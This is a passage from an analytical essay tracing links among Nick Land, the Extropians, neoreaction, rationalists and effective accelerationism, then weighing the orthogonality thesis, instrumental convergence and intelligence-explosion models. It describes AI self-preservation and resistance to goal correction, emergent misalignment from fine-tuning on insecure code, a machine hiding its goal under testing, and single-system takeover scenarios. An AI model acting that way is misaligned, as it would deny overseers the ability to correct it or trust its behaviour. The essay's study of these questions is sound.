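Common sources explain much of this resemblance. Both groups learned about feedback from cybernetics, and both read cyberpunk novels. Hayek influenced the Extropians directly. In his 2014 remarks, Land lists "catallaxy", Hayek's word for the order that arises from exchange, among terms that he thinks all express the same idea. He also mentions the Santa Fe Institute's research on complex systems, which inspired Kelly's *Out of Control*. Kelly was executive editor of *Wired*, which printed a long profile of the Extropians in 1994, the year his book appeared. Land credits the book with a large part in his thinking, but he had published "Circuitries" and "Machinic Desire" before it appeared,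 so it may have confirmed his view of capitalism and AI but can't have started it.

The British critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described this common culture in 1995 and called it the Californian Ideology. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017) presents it as a synthesis of two apparent opposites, the utopianism of the 1960s New Left and a belief in free markets. Anyone who absorbed this culture in the 1990s could have arrived at a theory of self-organizing machines and markets without reading either Land or the Extropians.

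### Neoreaction and the rationalists

Contact between the two traditions is much easier to document from 2007, when the programmer Curtis Yarvin began blogging as Mencius Moldbug. He became the first major writer of neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement. Yarvin argued that the universities, the press and the civil service, which he called "the Cathedral", hold the real power in a democracy. He wanted to replace elected government with a chief executive who would run the state as a company.

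Hanson and Yudkowsky were then writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning whose readers came to call themselves rationalists. Yarvin argued with them in its comments. In an August thread at Econlib (2007), an economics site, readers discussing Overcoming Bias were already mentioning Moldbug and Yudkowsky together.

In January 2010 Yarvin debated Hanson at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found. Writing as Moldbug (2010), in *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, he called it his first public appearance since the mid-1980s. They debated futarchy, Hanson's proposal that people should vote on what they want and use betting markets to decide which policies would achieve it. Hanson reports in *My Moldbug Debate* that Yarvin mainly objected that such markets could be manipulated. Suppose a builder will make five million dollars if a city approves a bridge,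 and the city will approve it if the market predicts that the bridge would make residents richer. If two million dollars of losing bets would produce that prediction, the builder would profit by placing them. Yarvin complained that Hanson's reply relied on experiments with undergraduates and on a model in which manipulation costs an infinite amount. In a real market the cost would depend on how much money better-informed traders were ready to bet against the builder.

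None of this concerned takeoff, but a related question came up at lunch on the Sunday. Peter (2010), a blogger who was there, writes in *Foresight 2010* that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether new intelligences would have many different goals or a single one. Yarvin and the rationalists evidently moved in the same circles. They also shared a low opinion of voters' reasoning, but Hanson wanted to keep elections for choosing a society's goals, while Yarvin wanted to abolish them.

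Michael Anissimov is the closest personal link between the two traditions. He was media director of the Singularity Institute, and after leaving he became a prominent neoreactionary. In 2013 he helped start the blog More Right, whose name plays on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. His move shows that neoreaction could attract people in the institute's circle, but not that the institute's theory led him there. His case for monarchy did not depend on an intelligence explosion.

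The investor Peter Thiel gave money to both sides. From 2006 he donated more than a million dollars to the Singularity Institute, and his venture fund later invested in Tlon, the software company Yarvin co-founded, as did Andreessen's firm. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* mentions reports that Thiel was funding Yarvin, and adds that Land had no such access to powerful people. These payments are better evidence of Thiel's interests than of a common doctrine, since an investor can back a company without sharing its founder's politics. His support for Yudkowsky's institute did not last. By 2025 Thiel was warning that a world state that stopped technology would be the Antichrist, and in lectures that year he gave Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might fill the role.

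Both of the best-known rationalist writers rejected neoreaction. In 2013, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote a long summary of its arguments, making them as persuasive as he could, and then answered them in "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ". He disputed the claim, made by Anissimov among others, that kings are more secure than elected governments, citing the many revolts and disputed successions in English history. A month later, after a news article had connected the two groups, Yudkowsky wrote that More Right was not an acknowledged offspring of LessWrong, that his own side explicitly favoured the Enlightenment, and that he had found Alexander's refutation convincing. These statements rule out a doctrinal alliance between the leading rationalists and neoreaction, but not influence on readers, some of whom followed both.

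### Land's "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land joined neoreaction in 2012 with "The Dark Enlightenment", a series of online essays he wrote in Shanghai. He discussed Yarvin by name and at length, so this debt is documented. He also quoted Thiel's 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

The series takes its main economic argument from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who compared an elected politician to a tenant and a king to an owner. A tenant with a four-year lease on a forest gains by felling every tree, but an owner would lose the value of later harvests. Hoppe argued that politicians who will soon leave office likewise spend what the country should have saved. This fits Land's older view that capital grows out of saving. He thinks voters in a democracy consume the savings that should have gone into building capital. The Cathedral plays the role that the "human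 security system" played in his 1990s essays. d'Ancona quotes Land's complaint that the Cathedral obstructs "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity".

Yarvin's remedy is a world of small states that companies own and run for profit. Residents would have no vote but could move elsewhere, and Yarvin expects the fear of losing them to make each state govern well. But a company with its own army and no court above it could close the border, and its shareholders would have a motive to do so whenever its most productive residents began to leave. Hoppe's economics also fits the historical record poorly, because democracies have accumulated most of the world's capital and absolute monarchies have often spent theirs on wars.

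Land's turn to Yarvin is also hard to reconcile with his own philosophy. If capitalism assembles itself through people regardless of what they intend, it should not need a better constitution. Yarvin wants order and admires rulers who can keep it, whereas Land spent the 1990s looking forward to the collapse of every structure that kept order. They agree on who their opponents are, but much less on what should happen once those opponents are gone.

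Land also took up racial theories that drove away many of his former allies. He writes of "human biodiversity", which d'Ancona calls a euphemism for racial science, and says that ethnic groups differ in average traits. He has predicted a "hyper-racism", which VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* summarizes as an intelligent elite advancing and leaving "genetic refuse" behind. But a difference between group averages doesn't prove a genetic cause, and group averages are a poor guide to any individual. In the late 1980s Land had treated racism as part of the compromise that kept capitalism from dissolving old loyalties. In 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where he taught, ended its relationship with him over his tweets about Muslims and immigrants. Brassier, his former editor, said that year that Land now offered only standard reactionary ideas.

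### Alexander's answer to Land

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (July 2014) is the clearest case of a rationalist writer answering Land by name. Moloch comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where he is a god who devours people and seems to stand for industrial civilization. Alexander uses the name for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value, although nobody wants the result.

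One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn 1,000 dollars a month, but each produces waste that costs every farm a dollar a month, so they earn nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If all the farmers install one, each earns 700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns 999, while everyone else earns 699. Every farmer has the same incentive, so the lake ends up as dirty as before. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, overwork and populations that grow to the limit of their food supply. He argues that technology makes it worse by removing the physical limits that have so far kept competitors from sacrificing everything, and that machines might eventually compete so efficiently that nothing people care about survives.

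Land would accept nearly all of this description, but he and Alexander disagree about how to respond. Land and other neoreactionaries used the name Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God", for the reality that punishes anyone who ignores it, and some of them thought people should submit to it. Alexander replied that such forces do not care about human beings and would destroy everyone who obeyed them. Other neoreactionaries hoped that a strong ruler could shut competition out of a single state. Alexander answered that the state would still have to compete with its neighbours, so the ruler would face the fish farmers' problem on a larger scale. He hoped instead for a superintelligence that shared human values and was powerful enough to end destructive competition everywhere.

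This is Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's solution to the control problem, which Alexander applied to a problem that Land had described as economic. The essay shows that by 2014 the two traditions were discussing the same process but could still draw opposite conclusions about it. Alexander's solution also relies on a single system, so if its builders got its values wrong, no competitor would remain to correct the mistake.

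Land had been reading the other side too. In March 2014 he mentioned people who had turned from building AI to guarding against it. He named nobody, but he may well have meant those at Yudkowsky's institute. More recently he has cited Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose 2008 paper argued that almost any advanced AI would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources. According to d'Ancona, Land credits Omohundro with the idea of these "basic drives" and compares them to Nietzsche's will to power. Land therefore describes where he thinks intelligence is going with a theory that AI-safety writers have used as a warning.

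### Where effective accelerationism came from

Writers have traced e/acc to Land, to the Extropians and to hostility towards effective altruism. The evidence is strongest for the last of these, which explains the movement's name, when it began and much of the founders' account of their motives. But hostility explains only what the founders opposed, since a movement against effective altruism could have argued for local charity or democratic control of AI, neither of which e/acc supported.

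Andreessen and the founders of effective accelerationism both credit Land, but they adopted only a narrow part of his thought. They left out what he drew from Deleuze and Marx, and Verdon's enthusiasm for machine successors could have come from Moravec as easily as from Land.

In spirit, e/acc is closer to the Extropians, who combined optimism, support for free markets and contempt for precaution more than thirty years earlier. Verdon named his computer company Extropic, which suggests that he knew the Extropians' central term. But this is weak evidence of a shared lineage, since he could have formed the name as the opposite of "entropic". Andreessen's list of "patron saints" gives a better idea of how the traditions came together. It includes Land, Hayek, Kelly, Kurzweil and von Neumann, as well as the online pseudonyms of e/acc's two founders. Andreessen could take a useful idea from each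 tradition and ignore the places where they conflict.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed a much longer lineage. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that a "bundle" of seven ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. They call the bundle TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through space, and longtermism the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. They think it leads people to neglect the harm AI does now for the sake of an imaginary utopia, and they want developers to build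 systems with a limited, well-defined purpose instead.

Good evidence supports part of this thesis. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all wrote for the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped develop longtermism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also cite a mid-1990s message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the message in 2023.

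Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, adopt the thesis and extend it to neoreaction. They treat TESCREAL as the latest form of the Californian Ideology and compare it to the stem of a letter Y, with an egalitarian branch and a neoreactionary one. To show where its reasoning can lead, they cite Bostrom's estimate that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If each such life counts as much as a living person's, even a tiny increase in the chance of that future outweighs any harm done today. This implication is a serious objection to a simple form of longtermism, though many longtermists also reject calculations in which tiny probabilities outweigh everything else.

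In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and overlooks the long history of left-wing and liberal transhumanism. Hughes had himself argued for a democratic transhumanism. Ozy Brennan, in a 2024 essay for *Asterisk*, objected that the acronym lumps together groups that disagree about most things. The dispute over AI supports this objection. Boucher and McAvan name Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the main singularity thinkers, one in favour and one against, and a category that includes both cannot explain why anyone hurries towards superintelligence or tries to stop it. Effective altruists have also given large sums to fight malaria and other present-day causes of death, and people who cared only about a distant utopia would not do that.

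The acronym also has no letter for accelerationism. Gebru and Torres's best evidence concerns the Extropians and their successors. It doesn't cover Land, who came to similar subjects through French philosophy. The Y links him to the others mainly through shared attitudes, such as impatience with democracy. Such similarities are weak evidence of a shared lineage, as Boucher and McAvan's own subject shows. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the AI executives Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all praised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, though Banks was a socialist who hated the very rich.

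### Land in San Francisco

Land's personal contact with Silicon Valley became conspicuous only after its investors had begun to quote him. In October 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson devoted much of a programme to a guest who claimed that Land's occult ideas had inspired the builders of AI. Several publications then ran long articles about Land. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* considers whether the attention is due to the rise of Vice President Vance, who is supposed to have read the same blogs. It favours the explanation that events have partly confirmed Land's theory, because AI companies are investing in one another in a loop that the whole American economy now depends on. But it attributes this loop to weak regulation and corporate decisions, and rejects Land's belief that the outcome is already settled.

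Land denies that his ideas shaped Silicon Valley, telling the magazine *Compact* that the influence ran "completely the other way". His citations of Moravec and his praise for Kelly support this account of the 1990s. But it understates his influence in the 2020s, when Andreessen and the founders of e/acc named him as a source.

In February 2026 Wolf Tivy, the founder of the magazine *Palladium*, held a party in San Francisco to welcome Land. VICE's reporter heard that the mansion belonged to David Holz, who runs the AI image company Midjourney. Guests included the musician Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Worldcoin with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Yarvin joined Land on stage, and the two men, the leading names of neoreaction for more than a decade, met for the first time. Land's debt to Yarvin in 2012 must therefore have come from reading his work.

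An audience member asked how the Dark Enlightenment had changed. Yarvin answered that the old visions of the future, on the left and the right, had failed, which left room for more radical ideas. Land still thought Yarvin's model of government was "completely unsurpassed" and wanted the world broken up into microstates, but he didn't think anyone expected this to happen soon. Outside, the podcaster Justin Murphy said he couldn't understand why they were so gloomy when their side had AI, cryptocurrency and power.

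## Whether a more intelligent system chooses its own goals

Land and the writers who want to solve the problem of control before takeoff describe much the same runaway process, and neither side expects the resulting machines to be kind to people by default. They disagree most deeply about whether a mind keeps its original goal as it makes itself more intelligent. Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky expect it to keep and defend that goal, so they want people to choose a good one before takeoff. Land expects it to outgrow any goal people give it, in which case no design for a friendly machine could last through a takeoff.

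### Bostrom's two theses

Yudkowsky had once trusted a greater mind to find the right values for itself. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom explains why nobody should count on this. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a mind could exist with almost any combination of the two. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

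Nick Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. Another is an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. The paperclip maximizer could understand why people find its goal absurd and still keep making paperclips.

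Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what is right and then do it. The objection fails if, as the philosopher David Hume thought, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's answer doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about his own pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit considered him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging his life to suit this preference.

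Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has limits. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very difficult in practice.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Omohundro had made a similar claim in 2008 about his basic drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A paperclip maximizer has a reason to stay in existence, because it can't make paperclips after someone switches it off. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.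 More intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would help it make more. Nearly all of these reasons also apply to the machine that counts sand.

Bostrom prefers not to call these instrumental goals "drives", because the word suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want. Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek unlimited resources. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count again and again, as long as checking didn't mean giving up anything it cared about.

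The two theses together explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal. It would compete with people for resources whatever its goal, and resist anyone who tried to correct it.

### Land's reply

Land answered in a series of posts on his blog Outside in, also known by its address, Xenosystems. The argument began as a dispute among neoreactionaries. Michael Anissimov, who had moved from Yudkowsky's institute to neoreaction, wanted the economy to serve something beyond itself. In "Monkey Business" (2013), Land replied that modernity consists in means taking over from ends. He dismissed the ends people wanted to protect as the status contests of apes.

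In "Against Orthogonality", Land applies this reply to AI. Bostrom and Omohundro accept that almost any advanced intelligence will seek to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its abilities. Land thinks these drives are the only purposes there are. In passages quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find energy, and it has grown into a desire for sweetness that people satisfy with calorie-free drinks.

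Land's claim about nature may well be true, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Someone who drinks a diet cola wants the sweetness for its own sake, whatever purpose that desire once served. If evolution keeps turning means into ends that no longer serve their original purpose, nature readily produces odd final goals, as Bostrom would expect. Land also mentions that evolution failed to make humans care about spreading their genes, a fact Yudkowsky uses to argue that programmers will find it hard to make a machine care about what they intend.

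Land's second argument, in "Will-to-Think", concerns what a mind should want. Writers on AI safety often imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he now opposes killing and can foresee what he would do after taking it. They conclude that an intelligent agent protects its goals. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land then asks, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence", and argues that anyone who gives reasons for refusing is already relying on thought to settle the question. He concludes that people really want a greater mind, because it would help them get more of whatever else they want.

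Land is right that nobody can argue against thinking without thinking. But refusing one particular pill is not a refusal to think, just as declining brain surgery with unknown side effects is not a rejection of medicine. Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, study how minds change before deciding, or take a smaller dose. The conclusion that people really want a greater mind also has a gap, since a mind far better at solving problems will help people only if it cares about their problems.

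### Wanting intelligence only as a means

Land's argument is stronger as a forecast. If many self-improving systems compete, Land thinks those devoted to their own intelligence will beat those with other goals, because nothing distracts them. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI that spends no resources on making useless paperclips would displace those that do, and it compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

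A simple case shows the size of this disadvantage. If one system puts everything into growth and doubles every year, while its rival spends 1 percent of its output on paperclips and so grows 1 percent more slowly, the paperclip maker will be half the size of the other after a hundred years and about a thousandth after a thousand. A very small overhead can therefore be fatal if the competition lasts long enough.

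But a clever paperclip maximizer would not make any paperclips during the race. It would put everything into growth, as its rival does, and start production once further growth was no longer useful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a case that supports this reply, in which aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip people make. Nobody on Earth loves paperclips, but people would easily work out how to make a great many. Someone who wants a thing only as a means can pursue it as skilfully as someone who loves it, whether that thing is paperclips or intelligence.

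If the competition never ends, however, a maximizer that puts off making paperclips in order to keep growing will never make any, and an observer could not distinguish it from the machine Land describes. Its goal matters only if competition eventually stops. Bostrom gives two reasons to think it could. One system might become powerful enough to have no serious rivals, and the expansion of the universe will in any case put the remaining matter out of reach, leaving nothing to grow into. A system that had wanted growth for the sake of paperclips could then use what it had gathered to make them.

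An April 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, restates Land's position with these replies in mind. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, and that a machine can pursue intelligence merely as a means. But it argues that such a machine is unlikely to outcompete its rivals, because keeping a fixed goal takes continuing work. "Paperclip" is a human idea about bent wire, so each time the machine arrives at a deeper theory of physics, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. Rivals that simply pursue more capability do not have to do this.

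Bostrom allows for something similar, since he lists saving storage among the reasons an agent might drop part of its own goal. But the saving looks small for a mind that has taken over a solar system, because a description of a paperclip does not get longer as the mind grows. The rivals have a translation problem too. "More intelligence" is, if anything, harder to define than "more paperclips", since people have argued for more than a century about what intelligence is. A machine that wanted to maximize it would have to decide whether speed, knowledge or the number of minds counted most, and decide again each time its theory of minds changed.

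A further difficulty for the idea of selection is that natural selection needs copies that differ from one another. It acts on organisms because they copy their genes imperfectly and cannot check the result. A machine can compare a copy of its software with the original, bit by bit, and delete the copy if they don't match, and it would have a strong motive to do so if it wanted to keep its goal. Selection among many independently built systems could still favour some goals over others, but it would have much less power to change the goals of a system already in the lead.

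The 2026 essay calls this kind of lock-in the strongest objection to its case. It replies that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it could not fully predict, so it could never stop being intelligent. This is plausible, but a ruler can spend part of its resources on security and the rest on whatever it likes, as states do. Land's conclusion would follow only if security took up all of the ruler's resources.

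Selection also does not reliably favor intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed to ants, which thrive because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that a mass of simple programs that copied and changed quickly might defeat a few very clever ones. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value intelligence very highly when it has nearly unlimited aims and a chance to become the first superintelligence. In other situations, it might do better to use its resources for something other than becoming more intelligent.

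Victory in such a contest also would not show that the winner's goal was worth having. Pollack, writing as a traditionalist, argues that if there is no purpose beyond nature, nothing obliges anyone to prefer the growth of intelligence, and he is free to choose human happiness or love of his neighbour. If there is such a purpose, he argues, Land has no grounds for being sure that it is intelligence. The effective accelerationists' appeal to thermodynamics fails in a similar way. Land's question of who will win matters a great deal for forecasting, but people can still have good reasons to support the side they expect to lose.

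### Taylor's oblique view

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, thinks both sides misdescribe how intelligence relates to goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) first distinguishes two versions of Bostrom's idea that Arbital had set out. The weak version is that agents can exist with any level of intelligence and any kind of goal. The strong version adds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. She then states Land's alternative, which he had called a diagonal, as the claim that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

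Taylor rejects the strong version of orthogonality because minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. A goal has to be about something, and a mind that learns more may find that the thing does not exist. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist wants to collect as much phlogiston as possible, the substance people then thought burning things gave off. Once he understands oxygen, he cannot carry on as before. He might collect flammable materials instead, or gases, or give up chemistry, but his original goal does not determine which. In the comments on her post, Taylor says that someone would likewise have to translate human values before they could guide a far more intelligent mind, and that the translation would differ from the original.

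Intelligence can also change the form of an agent's preferences. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three pennies less. A more intelligent agent is likely to notice this and settle on a consistent order, so intelligence and goals are not completely independent.

But the standard mathematical theory of rational choice allows any consistent ranking of outcomes, whether it puts apples above plums or the reverse. This is Taylor's main argument against Land's claim of convergence. The name "obliqueness thesis", which she credits to the LessWrong commenter Tsvi, suggests a line at some angle between the two positions. Her view is more believable than either extreme, but it predicts less because she gives no way to measure the angle. It gives little comfort to anyone who hopes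 to fix a machine's goals before takeoff. The machine might have to reinterpret even a goal that nobody tampers with, and its builders would need to influence how it did so.

### Two charges of equivocation

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how Bostrom's side uses the thesis. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they argue that the usual argument that AI is dangerous combines two premises that rely on different meanings of "intelligence". The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think this requires general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and question whether they are good. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes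 meaning between the premises, and they argue that keeping one meaning throughout makes one of the premises false.

This is a good criticism of anyone who says that a machine will surpass people in every respect yet be unable to wonder why it is making paperclips. But a mind that can examine its goal won't necessarily give it up. To judge a goal, a mind needs some standard, and the paperclip maximizer's standard is how many paperclips would result. It could consider Kant's ethics carefully and conclude that adopting them would lead to fewer paperclips.

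Müller and Cannon's first premise may also require less than they suppose. A machine that was merely excellent at planning, persuasion, engineering and designing other machines would be hard to stop, and these are all instrumental skills. It would need to reflect on its goals only if winning a conflict with humans required it. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that the damage would come from superintelligence.

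*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on the same side also defend the modest claim that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible, then proceed as if they had shown that such machines are likely. Bostrom's footnote about logical possibility confirms that the orthogonality thesis cannot support the stronger claim. The thesis refutes the view that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it does not establish how often a given way of building machines will produce bad behaviour. Estimating that requires looking at how machines actually acquire their goals.

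### How trained models acquire goals

Programmers train a modern language model by adjusting its internal settings over many examples. Whatever goal it ends up pursuing is a by-product of this training, not something they wrote into it. Two studies from 2025 examined the results.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same insecure code, but with users who said they wanted it for a security class, and the hostility did not appear. The first model had apparently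 learned something about the kind of character that would deceive a user, as well as a habit of writing bad code.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked a range of language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. More capable models were more consistent, and circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1 percent in the largest models. The more capable models also had more similar preferences and were less likely to accept changes to their future values.

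These results offer some support to everyone in this dispute. The spread of hostility from code to conversation fits Taylor's view that goals are tangled up with the rest of a mind. Bostrom's second thesis predicts the models' reluctance to have their values changed, although stating a preference in a questionnaire is very different from defending it. The convergence resembles Land's diagonal only superficially, because the models' shared preferences included valuing lives in some countries above lives in others, which has nothing to do with maximizing intelligence. A simpler explanation for their agreement is that the models had learned from much the same text.

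No such study could refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about every mind that could exist. Strange goals could still be possible even if no model tested had them, however many were tested. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would prove that one combination of intelligence and goal is possible. The models in both studies also come from one small region of Bostrom's graph, since they are all neural networks trained on human writing and none was superintelligent.

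Land's forecast is easier to test in principle, because it concerns what usually happens when systems improve themselves and compete. The 2026 essay lists results that would count against it, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards general capability, or narrow systems that regularly beat those devoted to intelligence. Neither study let models redesign themselves or compete for resources over many generations. Even in an experiment that did, it would be hard to tell whether a machine pursued intelligence as an end or as a means, since both theories predict that it would gather computing power and improve its own design. Researchers would have to make further improvement useless, for instance by giving the system one last task and a fixed date on which everything stops. A machine that pursued intelligence as a means would stop improving itself once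 there was too little time left to benefit. The kind of machine Land predicts would continue to the end, unless it guessed that it was being tested and had a reason to hide its goal.

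## Whether the runaway process is a program or an economy

A machine's goals matter most if one machine, or a few, will end up deciding what happens to everyone. Whether that happens depends on what is accelerating. Yudkowsky expected it to be a single program, Hanson expected it to be a trading economy, and Land thinks it is capital itself. Each view implies something different about who would hold power afterwards, how fast the change would come and how much warning people would get.

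| What accelerates | Concentration of power | Speed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program (Yudkowsky) | A single system gains control | Possibly days or weeks, once the program can redesign itself | Very little, because the decisive steps happen inside one project |
| A trading economy (Hanson) | Many owners share the gains, though unequally | The economy might come to double about every two weeks | Output, wages and share prices change all over the world |
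| Capital (Land) | Wealth serves its own growth, and its owners matter less and less | Centuries, with the pace rising towards a singularity | Five centuries of it, but no single event marks the loss of control |

Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky should watch the leading AI companies, while those who side with Hanson should watch statistics for the whole economy. Land gives people much less to look for, since he thinks the process began long ago.

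### Three feedback loops

In 2025 the research institute Forethought divided the feedback behind an intelligence explosion into three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs chips that do more work for the same money. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more of the factories, machine tools and power stations that chips depend on. Training a new model takes weeks or months, bringing a new chip design into production usually takes a year or more, and building a chip factory takes several years.

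The rival views differ in how much of the economy has to take part in the three loops. Yudkowsky's program needs only the first loop. It could run inside one company, on chips the company already has, and outsiders might notice nothing until the process was over. Hanson's economy uses all three loops, so it would involve chipmakers, builders and electricity companies in many countries. Land's circuit also uses all three, and adds the prices and profits that determine how much money goes into each.

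A wider loop is slower and easier to see, but power could still be concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Whoever controlled such a bottleneck could gain as much from economy-wide growth as Yudkowsky's leading project would gain from software.

Even the software loop can involve more than one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, provided that the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. *Foom & Doom 1*, an online essay, is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. It argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will suddenly emerge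 from it in one place. Measurements of today's AI would give little warning of such a takeoff, because they describe a different kind of machine. The essay's main evidence is the human brain, which proves that efficient general intelligence is possible, but not that one group could find the whole recipe before anyone else had found part of it.

### The condition for a software explosion

If a software explosion comes from methods like today's, researchers can at least say what it would require. Let R be all the research that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be the quality of the software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips could run. Suppose that

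S = R^r

so that each doubling of R doubles the software r times. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to S, which gives

dR/dt = k × R^r

This is the growth equation with r as its exponent. Raising R from 1 to 2 takes one unit of new research, and raising it from 2 to 4 takes two units, so each doubling needs twice as much research as the last. But each doubling also makes the software 2^r times as good, and it then does research 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the software improves by a factor of 2.30 and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With r = 0.8, it improves by a factor of 1.74 and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

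| r | Length of each doubling of R, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 months | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | R becomes infinite after 7.7 months |

Even when machines do all the research, software improvement accelerates only if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, so automating research is not enough for an explosion.

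### Estimates of r and the shortage of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Earlier that year Eth and Davidson had argued that automating AI research could set off a software explosion, and this later paper asks how fast and how large it would be. Its estimate starts from the record of computer vision, in which training became 1.4 doublings more efficient each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden then make a series of adjustments:

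| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models, as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning, bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever larger systems on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
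| The easier improvements will have run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

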